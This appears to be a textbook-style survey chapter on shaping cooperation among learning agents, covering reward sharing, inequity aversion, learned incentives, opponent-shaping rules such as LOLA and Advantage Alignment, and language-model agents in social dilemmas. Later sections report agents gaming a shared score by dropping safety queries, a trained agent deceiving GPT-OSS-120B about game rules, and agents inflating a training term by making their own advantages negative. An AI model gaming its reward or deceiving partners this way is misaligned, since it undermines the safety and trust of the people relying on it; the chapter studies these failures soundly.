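A team reward makes it hard for an agent to tell which of its actions helped, a difficulty researchers call the credit assignment problem. Suppose an action raises the agent's own return by Δ and does not affect the others' returns, and the agents' returns vary independently of one another, each with a standard deviation of σ between episodes. By the same calculation as for payoff tables, an agent trained on its own reward needs about 8σ²/Δ² episodes of each action to detect the difference. If the reward is instead the sum of all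 n agents' returns, the difference is still Δ but the variance is n times as large, so the agent needs n times as many episodes. Dividing the sum by n does not help, because it shrinks the difference and the standard deviation by the same factor.

Some agents may also stop contributing, which is known as the lazy agent problem. An agent with competent teammates receives a high reward even if it does nothing, and its own clumsy attempts may lower that reward by getting in their way. This looks like free-riding, but it is a failure to learn rather than a problem with incentives, because the agent would earn more if it contributed well.

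Hughes and colleagues raise further objections to team reward. The credit problem gets worse as the group grows, privacy may prevent anyone from collecting all the rewards, and agents trained this way adapt too closely to the partners they trained with.

Guo and colleagues measured how much sharing works best in the nine SocialJax environments. The ratio in the table is the weight on each of the other agents' rewards relative to the weight on the agent's own, so 0 is own reward and 1 is team reward. All agents in a run used the same ratio. The entries are mean returns, with standard deviations in brackets.

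| Environment | Own reward | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | Team reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 39 (5) | 93 (1) | 162 (0) | 163 (0) | 164 (0) |
| Commons Harvest, open | 67 (0) | 70 (1) | 283 (42) | 393 (21) | 420 (35) |
| Commons Harvest, closed | 71 (1) | 191 (18) | 311 (30) | 323 (18) | 338 (29) |
| Commons Harvest, partnership | 69 (0) | 136 (27) | 292 (17) | 328 (14) | 342 (17) |
| Clean Up | 0 (0) | 1,260 (87) | 1,780 (340) | 1,310 (410) | 970 (90) |
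| Coop Mining | 446 (49) | 727 (9) | 741 (7) | 729 (17) | 726 (9) |
| Mushrooms | 232 (5) | 342 (65) | 415 (11) | 410 (11) | 398 (1) |
| Gift Refinement | 105 (0) | 184 (27) | 299 (25) | 342 (65) | 505 (18) |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena | 144 (40) | 233 (48) | 260 (23) | 226 (12) | 227 (17) |

Own reward gives the lowest return in every environment. Team reward gives the highest in five of the nine, but in Clean Up its return is 45% lower than with a ratio of 0.5. With seven agents, each agent keeps a quarter of its reward at this ratio, the share that also worked best in Willis and colleagues' Clean Up experiments. Guo and colleagues suggest that letting agents keep some of their own reward makes credit assignment easier, which fits the results, but they did not measure credit assignment directly.

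Their explanation for Gift Refinement is less convincing. They attribute the steep drop in returns below full sharing to a strong incentive to free-ride. But a token triples when an agent gives it away, so by this rule alone a gift benefits the giver at any ratio above 1/3. The low returns at ratios of 0.5 and 0.75 suggest that the agents also had trouble learning to exchange gifts.

### Smaller teams and learned mixtures

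Another way to reduce the noise is to share rewards with fewer agents. In *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning*, Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022) divided agents into teams and gave each agent its team's average reward. An agent then needs to know only its teammates' rewards, and only teammates have to agree to share. In a Clean Up game with six agents, teams of two or three earned more than either a single team of six or six agents with their own rewards.

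Radke and colleagues' other experiment used 30 agents who met in random pairs to play a Prisoner's Dilemma. Cooperating cost 1 and gave the partner a benefit b. When b was 2, agents in five teams of six learned to cooperate with teammates and defect on everyone else. When b was 5, they cooperated with outsiders too. By the researchers' analysis of a single round, this requires at least a 1/3 chance of meeting a teammate, but here the chance was only about 1/5. The analysis also assumes that an agent does not know its partner's team, whereas the trained agents did. An agent that knows its partner is an outsider does better in a single round by defecting, so the cooperation with outsiders remains unexplained.

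The shared part of a mixed reward can also be learned from examples. In *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas*, Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026) recorded 500 episodes of random play in a two-agent version of Commons Harvest, with a sudden loss of apples halfway through each. They ranked the episodes by how well the group withstood the loss, then fitted a reward function that gave higher totals to higher-ranked episodes. Each agent trained on this shared reward plus its own.

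In a larger test with four agents, agents with the mixed reward ate the last apple in 6 of 50 episodes, compared with 25 of 50 for agents with only their own reward. They also ate more apples on average, 22.9 compared with 16.7. But some other reward functions that Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues tried made agents so cautious that they preserved the apples and ate few of them. The method also requires access to the full state of the game, and the best version relied on features the researchers designed by hand.

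### Inequity aversion

Inequity aversion makes an agent's training reward depend on differences between rewards. Hughes and colleagues took the formula from the economists Fehr and Schmidt, who published it in 1999:

Uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(n − 1) × Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(n − 1) × Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

Both sums run over all other agents j. The first penalty applies when others earn more than the agent, and the second when they earn less. Researchers often call these penalties envy and guilt, although for an artificial agent they are only terms in a formula.

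In the Prisoner's Dilemma, R and P stay the same because both players receive equal rewards. T falls from 5 to 5 − 5β, so guilt removes greed if β is above 0.4. S falls from 0 to −5α, so envy increases fear. Guilt can therefore turn the game into a Stag Hunt, but it cannot make cooperation dominant, because two defectors receive equal rewards and neither is penalised. Envy helps only if it can lead agents to change one another's behaviour, for example through punishment.

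In a Markov game, agents collect rewards at different times, and comparing them at each step would penalise an agent every time it ate an apple. Hughes and colleagues therefore compared smoothed rewards, which they updated at every step by

eᵢ(t) = γλ eᵢ(t − 1) + rᵢ(t),

where λ sets how long past rewards count. Every agent could observe everyone's smoothed reward. The smoothing also explains why a small β can have a large effect. If γλ = 0.95, an apple adds a total of 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … = 20 to the agent's smoothed reward over time. With β = 0.05, an agent that stays ahead of everyone else loses 20 × 0.05 = 1 through later penalties, as much as it gained from the apple.

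In the 2018 experiments, groups of five agents learned with an actor-critic method, a policy gradient method that also learns a value function. When the agents had guilt, two of the five consistently cleaned the river in Clean Up, and the group collected many apples. This worked only if most or all of the agents had guilt, because an agent without it could exploit the others. Envy did not help in Clean Up, because fining free-riders discourages them from eating but does not teach them to clean.

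In Commons Harvest, guilt helped only a little, but a single agent with envy was enough to make the harvest sustainable. It learned to fine agents that ate too much, and each fine reduced its own reward by 1 and the fined agent's by 50. The other agents could connect the fines to overharvesting because the fines came right after it, whereas the loss of future apples came much later. Delaying the envy penalty removed this benefit. Even without the delay, the group lost a large part of its total reward to fines.

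Inequity aversion did less well in later comparisons. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) tested it in two-agent versions of Clean Up. The inequity-averse agents collected apples but competed for them, and earned less than agents that could give rewards to one another. Wei and colleagues found that inequity-averse agents also earned less than agents with a plain team reward.

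### Social value orientation

With social value orientation, a designer gives each agent a target for how it should divide rewards between itself and others. The version in SocialJax comes from *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning*. It describes the current division by the angle θ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward) and uses the training reward

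Uᵢ = rᵢ − w |θ_target − θ|.

A target of 45° means equal rewards. At 90°, the ideal split gives everything to the others, although the agent still gains from its own reward. To use the formula, the agent needs to know the others' average reward but doesn't need their agreement.

The target angle can change which game the agents face. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with w = 4 and angles converted to radians, a target of 45° lowers the payoff for exploiting a cooperator from 5 to 1.9, below the 3 for mutual cooperation. But it also lowers the exploited player's payoff from 0 to −3.1, so a player who expects the other to defect still does better by defecting. This incentive, called fear, makes the game a Stag Hunt. A target of 90° makes cooperation dominant.

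Guo and colleagues trained groups in which every agent had the same target:

| Target angle | 0° | 22.5° | 45° | 67.5° | 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commons Harvest, open | 80 | 69 | 68 | 238 | 255 |
| Clean Up | 0 | 0 | 51 | 1,060 | 1,411 |
| Mushrooms | 6 | 51 | 292 | 321 | 401 |

A target of 45° had little effect in the first two environments. Because the angle depends only on the ratio of rewards, agents that all earn little are as close to this target as agents that all earn a lot. At 90°, agents earned more in Clean Up than with a team reward, but much less in Commons Harvest, where they sometimes left apples uneaten for others. The comparison between angles somewhat favours 90°, because the researchers chose the weight w at that angle and then used it for the others.

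A target of 0° is labelled "individualistic", but unlike own reward, it penalises an agent whenever others earn anything. This may be why agents with this target earned only 6 in Mushrooms, where some mushrooms benefit everyone else, while agents with own reward earned 232.

### Combining altruism and fairness

A weighted sum of rewards treats one more apple the same whether it goes to a rich agent or a poor one. Wei and colleagues replace it with a formula that also favours equality. For two agents with returns Rᵢ and Rⱼ, agent i maximises

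(s Rᵢ^ρ + (1 − s) Rⱼ^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where s is the weight on its own return. At ρ = 1 this is the usual weighted sum, and the value of unequal returns falls as ρ gets smaller. For Clean Up they chose s = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2. With these values, an agent that earns 5 while its partner earns nothing gets a training reward of only 0.01, while two agents that earn 3 each both get 3.

The next table shows when cooperation is the better choice in the three standard games if both agents use the same reward. The percentages are the partner's rate of cooperation.

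| Training reward | Prisoner's Dilemma | Stag Hunt | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | Never | Above 67% | Below 50% |
| Team reward | Always | Above 17% | Always |
| Guilt only (β = 0.6) | Above 50% | Above 42% | Always |
| Envy only (α = 0.6) | Never | Above 79% | Never |
| Altruism and fairness (s = 0.3, ρ = 0.2) | Above 5% | Above 27% | Always |

The combined reward still leaves some fear in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but so little that almost any learner would learn to cooperate. In the Stag Hunt, a team reward has a lower tipping point than the combined reward.

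Wei and colleagues tested the combined reward on pairs of agents in a version of Clean Up where half of all attempts to clean failed. Both agents in a pair used the same reward, and each method had ten runs. Pairs with the combined reward earned 0.31 apples per step, compared with 0.18 with a team reward, 0.14 with inequity aversion and 0.12 with own reward. Both agents cleaned regularly in nine of the ten runs with the combined reward, while only one of the two agents ever did with a team reward. When cleaning worked normally, both cleaned in six of ten runs.

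In Commons Harvest the combined reward also did best, at 0.72 apples per step compared with 0.58 for a team reward, but this was with a single random seed. For each game, the researchers chose s and ρ by searching over values in that game. They compared their method only with ordinary learners and inequity aversion from 2018, not with partial sharing. Partial sharing did better than a team reward in four of the nine SocialJax environments, including Clean Up.

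### Social influence

The rewards so far depend on what other agents earn. Jaques and colleagues proposed a reward in 2019 that depends on what they do. It adds a bonus when an agent's action affects the actions of others, and Wei and colleagues credit it with better coordination and meaningful communication between agents. The bonus compares the probabilities of agent j's actions given what agent i did with the average of those probabilities over everything that i might have done:

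bonus = Σ D( P(aⱼ | aᵢ) ‖ P(aⱼ) )

The sum is over the other agents, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Suppose an agent cooperates half the time. Its partner sees each choice, then cooperates with probability 0.9 if the agent cooperated and 0.1 if it defected. The partner cooperates half the time on average, so the bonus is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37. If the partner ignores the agent, the bonus is zero.

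An agent can use this reward on its own without knowing what rewards others receive, but it needs a model of how they respond to its actions. The bonus would be the same if the partner instead cooperated mainly after the agent defected. It therefore rewards influence whether or not that leads to cooperation, and it does not directly reduce greed or fear. This makes it better suited to coordination problems, where agents mainly need to respond to one another.

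### Payments that agents learn to make

Agents can also change one another's rewards themselves. In the method of Yang and colleagues, called LIO (Learning to Incentivize Others), each agent has an ordinary policy and a separate incentive function, a neural network that decides how much to pay each of the others for what they do. If xᵢⱼ is the payment from agent i to agent j, agent j trains on

rⱼ + Σ xᵢⱼ, summed over all other agents i.

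The agents repeat four steps:

1. They play an episode and pay one another.
2. Each updates its policy on its own reward plus the payments it received.
3. They play another episode with the new policies.
4. Each adjusts its incentive function to increase its own game reward in this second episode, minus a cost for the payments it made in the first.

The second episode is necessary because an incentive only has an effect once the recipient has learned from it. If giving incentives were just another action in an ordinary learner's policy, the benefit would come many episodes later, and the learner would find it hard to connect that benefit to the incentive. LIO instead calculates how an incentive changes the recipient's learning update. This makes it a form of opponent shaping, in which an agent learns while accounting for how its own behaviour changes what other agents learn.

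In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, paying an agent just over 2 for cooperating makes cooperation dominant. If each agent pays the other this amount, the payments cancel out and each ends up with 3. But if only one agent can pay, it does better by defecting and paying its partner just over 1 to cooperate. It then keeps almost 4, while its partner ends up barely better off than under mutual defection.

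Yang and colleagues proved that two LIO agents learn to cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma if they can calculate their gradients exactly. In experiments, agents that estimated their gradients came close to full cooperation. But when a LIO agent played with an ordinary policy gradient learner, the LIO agent rewarded the other for cooperating and defected itself. Recipients cannot refuse rewards in this method. Both agents had to use LIO for the group to benefit in this game.

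In the Escape Room game, one agent has to pull a lever and lose 1 point so that another can leave through a door and earn 10. Ordinary learners never managed this, and those with a "give reward" action succeeded in only some of 20 runs. Pairs of LIO agents came close to the best possible total of 9. In two-agent Clean Up, one LIO agent specialised in cleaning, while the other collected most of the apples and rewarded the cleaner. Together they earned almost as much as a single controller trained on both agents' rewards, though this was tested in only five runs. Late in training, the harvester also began to reward cleaning attempts that missed. By then its partner rarely missed, so the harvester had little recent experience from which to learn to tell misses from successful cleaning.

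LIO needs a lot of information. Its basic form gives each agent access to the others' policies and learning updates. In a decentralised version, agents estimate these, but they still have to know the others' observations, actions and rewards.

### Private and team incentives in language-model agents

Language models can respond to an incentive that is only described to them, without training on it. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) tested this in a text game for two agents. Each agent chooses among several options, one of which is secretly unsafe, and only the other agent can find out which. To find out, the other agent must make a query that lowers its reward by k and give up 0.35 that it could earn from its own task. It can then post a warning.

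In one test, the partner followed a script in which a query always led to team success, while the query cost k and the tested agent's share a of the team reward varied independently. A query earned the agent a − k and its own task earned 0.35, so querying was in its private interest only if a exceeded 0.35 + k. Team success was worth 1 in total, so querying was good for the pair at all the costs tested, even when a was below this threshold. With an equal split of the team reward, the agent's private interest matches the pair's only if k is below 0.15.

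Three of the five models switched close to the predicted threshold in 3,015 decisions each, with an average error of 0.013 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.024 for Nemotron-3 Ultra and 0.030 for Claude Opus 4.8. Muse Spark 1.1 and Fable 5 queried most of the time whatever their share. With a scripted partner, Fable queried in 97.9% of the decisions where doing so was against its private interest, although it answered all questions about the payoffs correctly. In some of its explanations, it acknowledged the loss and prioritized keeping the other agent safe. But in the full game, where both agents made their own choices, it queried only 5.6% of the time at a cost of 0.15.

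Malenfant also found a version of the credit problem in a further experiment, where models rewrote their own instructions to raise a shared score for the whole episode. With Muse, team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, but the query rate fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. The option that looked most valuable had always been the unsafe one, so the agents could avoid it without asking. Team success fell to 12.5% when the unsafe option no longer followed this pattern, and to zero when the pattern was reversed.

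To reward the contribution itself, Malenfant replayed each episode with and without the query, in several versions that looked the same but had different unsafe options. A query earned credit only if it improved the result in every version. Instructions developed this way kept all five tested models querying after the pattern changed, but the three smaller ones often failed to use the warnings they received.

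## Learning rules that account for other agents' learning

In games with greed, a partner that trains on its own reward can exploit an agent that trains on a team reward. Opponent shaping can avoid this without changing any agent's reward, although LIO does it by giving other agents extra reward. The agent still maximises its own return, but its learning update accounts for how its behaviour affects what its partner learns. If the agent rewards cooperation and punishes defection, its partner has a reason to learn to cooperate, which raises the agent's own return.

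### The LOLA update

Foerster and colleagues introduced the best-known rule of this kind, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), in 2017. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of the two agents' policies, V₁ and V₂ their expected returns, and ∇₁ and ∇₂ the gradients with respect to θ₁ and θ₂. An independent learner changes θ₁ to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂), as if θ₂ were fixed. A LOLA agent increases

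V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂(θ₁)), where Δθ₂(θ₁) = η∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂).

Here Δθ₂ is the step that the partner would take next if it were an independent gradient learner with step size η. It is a function of θ₁ because the direction that raises the partner's return depends on the agent's policy. For a small step,

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ V₁ + (Δθ₂)ᵀ∇₂V₁.

Differentiating the right-hand side with respect to θ₁ gives three terms:

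| Term | Formula | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Own return | ∇₁V₁ | Raises the agent's return against the partner's current policy |
| Shaping | η(∇₁∇₂V₂)∇₂V₁ | Steers the partner's next step towards what benefits the agent |
| Anticipation | η(∇₁∇₂V₁)∇₂V₂ | Adapts to the partner's next policy, taking the partner's step as given |

The shaping term multiplies two quantities. ∇₂V₁ is how much the agent gains from a change in the partner's policy, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ is how much the agent can alter the partner's incentive to make that change. Foerster and colleagues left out the anticipation term because they were interested in shaping, so the LOLA update with step size δ is

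θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ[∇₁V₁ + η(∇₁∇₂V₂)∇₂V₁].

### One update in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

Suppose the partner cooperates with probability q in every round. The agent cooperates with probability a if the partner cooperated in the previous round, and with probability b if the partner defected. Learning adjusts these three probabilities directly, they all start at 1/2, and both players care about their average payoff per round. The agent's overall rate of cooperation is p = qa + (1 − q)b, and the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 give

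V₁ = 1 + 4q − p − pq

V₂ = 1 + 4p − q − pq.

The partner's slope, which is its gain per unit of extra cooperation, is

(4 − q)(a − b) − (1 + p).

At the start a equals b, so the slope is −1.5 and the partner is learning to defect. The agent can change this slope, because each unit of a raises it by 3 and each unit of b lowers it by 4. Each unit of q is worth 3.5 to the agent, so if the partner's step size η is 0.2, the shaping term is 0.2 × 3.5 × 3 = 2.1 for a and 0.2 × 3.5 × (−4) = −2.8 for b.

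| | Cooperation after cooperation, a | Cooperation after defection, b |
|---|---|---|
| Own return | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| Shaping | 2.10 | −2.80 |
| Total | 1.35 | −3.55 |

With δ = 0.1, the update moves a to 0.635 and b to 0.145, a step towards tit-for-tat. The partner updates at the same time and lowers q to 0.2, but its slope at the new values is about +0.62, so its next step will raise q. An independent learner in the agent's place would have lowered both a and b to 0.425, and the partner would have kept learning to defect.

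The result depends on how fast the partner learns. If η is below about 0.07, the shaping term is too small to outweigh the immediate loss from cooperating, and both a and b fall. The example also leaves out the opening round. If each agent has all five probabilities, both start at random and γ = 0.9, the shaping term again raises cooperation after the partner cooperated and lowers it after the partner defected, but it also lowers cooperation in the first round. The partner loses 2 by cooperating if the agent cooperates and only 1 if the agent defects, so when the agent cooperates less in the first round, the partner loses slightly less by cooperating. Tit-for-tat's cooperative first move has to come from later updates.

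Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA on a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 0, −1, −2 and −3. Over 50 runs with exact gradients, pairs of LOLA agents mostly learned tit-for-tat and averaged −1.06 per round, while pairs of independent learners averaged −1.98. LOLA agents averaged −1.17 when they had to estimate their gradients from play. In the Coin Game, about 80% of the coins that LOLA agents collected were of their own colour. The share fell to about 60% when each agent had to infer its partner's policy from observed behaviour instead of reading its parameters.

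The table below shows an agent's average payoff when it uses the row's rule and its partner uses the column's rule.

| | Independent partner | LOLA partner |
|---|---|---|
| Independent learning | −1.99 | −1.54 |
| LOLA | −1.28 | −1.04 |

An agent earned more with LOLA whichever of the two rules its partner used. Foerster and colleagues also tried a second-order version, which assumes that the partner uses LOLA. Against a LOLA partner, it earned −1.17, less than LOLA's −1.04, so an agent had no incentive to switch to the second-order version. They tested only gradient-based rules, so an agent with a broader search might still be able to exploit a LOLA learner.

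### Instability and mistaken assumptions about the partner

LOLA can move agents away from an outcome that neither has a reason to leave. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (Letcher, Foerster and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with two riders who face opposite directions on a tandem and pedal with forces x and y. The riders minimise (x + y)² − 2x and (x + y)² − 2y, so each prefers to pedal forwards, but both lose if their forces do not cancel out. Independent learners stop when x + y = 1, while LOLA agents with a step size of 0.1 settle at x + y = 4/3. If they pedal equally hard, each one's loss rises from 0 to 0.44. This happens because each agent pedals harder in the mistaken expectation that the other will ease off in response.

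An older rule, which Letcher and colleagues call LookAhead, keeps the anticipation term and drops the shaping term. It stops at x + y = 1, but it does not produce reciprocity. In the Prisoner's Dilemma example, the anticipation term is 0.6 for a and −0.3 for b, so the LookAhead totals are −0.15 and −1.05. Because both totals are negative, the agent learns to cooperate less after either action. Letcher and colleagues also found that LookAhead agents mostly defect in the repeated game.

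Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS), the method Letcher and colleagues proposed, starts from LookAhead and adds a fraction of the shaping term. The fraction is normally 1. If the shaping term opposes the LookAhead direction, SOS reduces the fraction enough that the whole update still points the same way as LookAhead. SOS also shrinks the fraction towards zero near points where every agent's own gradient is zero. Letcher and colleagues proved that, with small enough steps, SOS converges to any stable fixed point that it starts close to. A stable fixed point is the counterpart of a local minimum for several learners with different objectives. In experiments, SOS learned tit-for-tat about as well as LOLA.

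SOS still assumes that the partner is an independent learner, which is false when two shaping agents meet. Raising the order of LOLA only moves the mistake, because an agent that models its partner as a LOLA learner is wrong if the partner does the same. Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022), in *COLA*, looked for a pair of updates f₁ and f₂ that are correct about each other. With L₁ and L₂ as the agents' losses and α as the step size, they must satisfy

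f₁ = −α∇₁L₁(θ₁, θ₂ + f₂)

f₂ = −α∇₂L₂(θ₁ + f₁, θ₂).

COLA trains two neural networks to output f₁ and f₂ by minimising the difference between the two sides of each equation. In the tandem game with α = 1, the squared difference was practically zero for COLA, 128 for LOLA and 131,072 for sixth-order LOLA, so adding orders to LOLA made its assumptions worse.

Willi and colleagues showed that even fully consistent updates can leave stable fixed points, disproving the earlier suspicion that LOLA leaves them because of its false assumption. COLA converged over a wider range of step sizes than LOLA and reached a nearly optimal total payoff in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, but it did not learn tit-for-tat. Consistency therefore does not guarantee reciprocity, and an agent that cooperates without reciprocating may be easy to exploit.

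### Dependence on parameters, and cost

LOLA's update also depends on how a policy is parameterized. In the example, suppose the partner's parameter is φ = 2q instead of q. The partner behaves as before, but a gradient step in φ changes q only a quarter as much, so the shaping term also shrinks to a quarter. The totals become −0.23 for a and −1.45 for b, and the agent no longer learns to return cooperation in this update.

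In *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022) found the same problem in neural networks. They gave two networks with the same architecture different weights that produced identical behaviour. After a single LOLA update, the networks had very different policies. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, LOLA with neural networks often learned to always defect, whereas LOLA with five separate probabilities learned tit-for-tat. The problem is worse if an agent has to infer its partner's policy, because it cannot tell from observed behaviour which parameters produced it.

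POLA measures the size of an update by how much the agent's action probabilities change. The agent looks for the policy with the highest reward after the partner responds, minus a penalty for moving away from its current behaviour, and assumes that the partner updates in the same way. As a result, two policies that behave alike before an update also behave alike after it. Finding the exact update is usually infeasible, so practical versions approximate it with many gradient steps, each of which must pass through the partner's simulated learning. POLA learned to reciprocate more reliably than LOLA but took more computation.

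Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues (2024), in *LOQA*, removed the simulated learning steps. LOQA assumes that the partner chooses actions according to their Q-values, with

probability of b in state s = exp Q₂(s, b) / Σ exp Q₂(s, b′),

where the sum runs over all the partner's actions b′. If cooperation and defection have equal Q-values, the partner cooperates half the time. If the agent's behaviour raises the value of cooperation by 1, this becomes 73%. The agent can therefore estimate how its own actions change the partner's returns, and through them the partner's behaviour, without differentiating through an update. If the agent defects more often after the partner defects, defection becomes less valuable to the partner and so less likely.

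In a three-by-three version of the Coin Game, LOQA agents earned 0.3 per step with each other, compared with 0.35 for two agents that always cooperated. Against an agent that always defected, LOQA agents lost 0.05 per step and POLA agents lost 0.03. LOQA took 2 hours to train on one graphics processor, and POLA took 8. LOQA still requires the partner's Q-values or an estimate of them.

### Advantage Alignment

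Advantage Alignment, which Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues introduced in 2024, reduces shaping to a change in how much credit each action gets. An agent's advantage in round t, Aᵢ(t), is how much better its return from that round onwards is than expected. Policy gradient methods normally reinforce the agent's action in proportion to A₁(t). Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, give the replacement as

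A₁(t) + βγ A₂(t) × Σ γ^(t−k) A₁(k), summed over all earlier rounds k.

The added term multiplies the partner's current advantage by the discounted sum of the agent's own advantages so far, and β sets the term's strength. The term reinforces actions that help the partner if the agent has been doing well and discourages them if it has been doing badly.

For example, if two agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma at random, with γ = 0.9 and β = 1, and we count only the previous round, each earns an average of 2.25 per round. If one cooperates, its payoff is on average 0.75 lower and its partner's is 1.75 higher. The credit for cooperating is therefore −0.75 + 0.9 × 1.75 × 0.9 × A₁(t − 1).

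| Previous round | Agent's advantage in that round | Credit for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| Only the partner cooperated | 2.75 | 3.15 |
| Both defected | −1.25 | −2.52 |
| Only the agent cooperated | −2.25 | −3.94 |

The credit for defecting has the opposite sign in every row, so the agent learns to copy its partner's previous move. With β = 0, only the −0.75 remains, and the agent learns to defect in all four cases.

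This calculation needs no second derivatives, whereas the computation LOLA requires grows with the square of the number of parameters. That makes Advantage Alignment practical for language models with billions of parameters. During training, though, each agent's update requires access to the other agent's advantages. Piche and colleagues also found that if β is too large, agents can increase the added term by making their own advantages negative, since the product of two negative numbers is positive.

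### Language models trained on three dilemmas

Piche and colleagues used three games of ten rounds each. The first was the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. They called the actions A and B and did not name the game, to keep the models from recalling advice about it.

In the second game, Split No-Comm, two players divide hats, books and balls. Each kind of item is worth 1 or 10 to each player, and both players know all the values. They simultaneously propose how many of each item to keep, and if their proposals for an item exceed the supply, each player gets a share proportional to their request. The total payoff is highest if every item goes to whoever values it more, but each player can gain by asking for everything.

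The third game, Trust-and-Split, adds private information and conversation. Two players divide ten coins. Each sees only its own rock-paper-scissors hand, and each coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. The players each send a message and then make their proposals. Afterwards the game reveals both hands, so each player can tell whether the other lied. If the player with the winning hand always gets all the coins, each player averages 50 per round. If both always ask for everything, they get five coins each and average 27.5.

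The researchers first trained open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, on their own rewards, with each model playing against itself. Every model became greedy in every game, even the models that had started out fairly cooperative in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Trust-and-Split, the agents told each other their hands truthfully but still asked for all the coins. The social norms the models had picked up before this training evidently did not prevent the usual result of independent learning.

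They then trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with Advantage Alignment, using eight random seeds. In Trust-and-Split they also trained the model on the sum of both players' rewards, which gives the agents the same incentives as a team reward. The table shows average payoffs per round in that game, with standard deviations across seeds in brackets. Each average covers 256 games per seed.

| First agent's training | Second agent's training | First agent | Second agent |
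|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | Own reward | 27.5 (0) | 27.5 (0) |
| Summed reward | Summed reward | 49.9 (0.1) | 49.9 (0.1) |
| Summed reward | Own reward | 17.5 (1.4) | 50.6 (0.3) |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 (8.5) | 41.6 (8.5) |
| Advantage Alignment | Own reward | 26.2 (1.4) | 30.0 (1.4) |
| Advantage Alignment | Summed reward | 44.9 (6.3) | 37.1 (9.6) |

The first three rows form an empirical payoff matrix with R = 49.9, T = 50.6, P = 27.5 and S = 17.5. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which greed (T − R) is only 0.7 and fear (P − S) is 10. Training on summed reward worked best when both agents did it, so it is the obvious choice for a designer who controls both. But an agent trained on summed reward lost heavily to a greedy partner.

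If each agent's designer chooses separately between training it on its own reward and training it with Advantage Alignment, the payoffs in the table form a Stag Hunt. With a partner trained with Advantage Alignment, an agent earns 41.6 if it is trained the same way and 30.0 if it is trained on its own reward. With a partner trained on its own reward, the agent earns 26.2 if trained with Advantage Alignment and 27.5 if trained on its own reward. By these averages, Advantage Alignment is the better choice if there is more than about a 10% chance that the partner uses it too.

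Two of the eight seeds behind the 41.6 average ended at the greedy payoff, which implies that the other six averaged about 46. The two failed seeds also began to break the required output format. Piche and colleagues trace this to a growing mismatch between the probabilities with which the model generated its text and those used in training, so these runs seem to have failed at least partly for technical reasons.

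Results in the other games were similar. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Advantage Alignment agents mostly cooperated with each other, and against a constant defector they lost only the first round. In Split No-Comm they earned 109.8 with each other, about 86% of the maximum, while two constant defectors earned 82.5 each. Against a defector, the agents earned 82.0 and a fixed cooperator earned 68.3. The agents also took advantage of the fixed cooperator, earning 134 to its 102.7. An untrained model instructed to play tit-for-tat roughly did so in the Prisoner's Dilemma but failed to cooperate robustly in the two splitting games.

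A harder test is to train a new agent specifically to beat a fixed one. When Piche and colleagues did this against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model from OpenAI, running with low reasoning effort, the new agent began to exploit it after about 50 training steps. One tactic was to claim that scissors beat rock, which GPT-OSS-120B accepted. In a single run, a new agent also learned to exploit GPT-5 nano. Against the fixed Advantage Alignment agents, the new agent found nothing better than cooperation, which is what we would expect if they had learned to reciprocate. The two exploited models were not the strongest available even in 2025, and more reasoning might have protected them.

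Piche and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time, with three seeds each:

| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| No alignment term (β = 0) | 1.0 | 83.5 | 29.0 |
| No earlier versions as partners | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| No grouped baseline | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |

In the full method, each agent plays half its games against earlier versions of itself. Without these games, the agents became greedy in Split No-Comm. The grouped baseline estimates an advantage by comparing games that share the same random events, such as the hands dealt in Trust-and-Split. Without this baseline, learning stalled in Trust-and-Split. Only the alignment term was necessary in all three games.

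The method may not transfer easily to other models. When Piche and colleagues tried it on Olmo3 7B without retuning the settings, all three runs broke down after about 400 steps and produced garbled output. They also did not test games with more than two players.

### From extortion to cooperation

The methods described so far build shaping into the update. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) argues that ordinary learning can produce shaping if agents train with sufficiently varied partners. The paper's explanation depends on extortion, a kind of strategy that Press and Dyson described in 2012 for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

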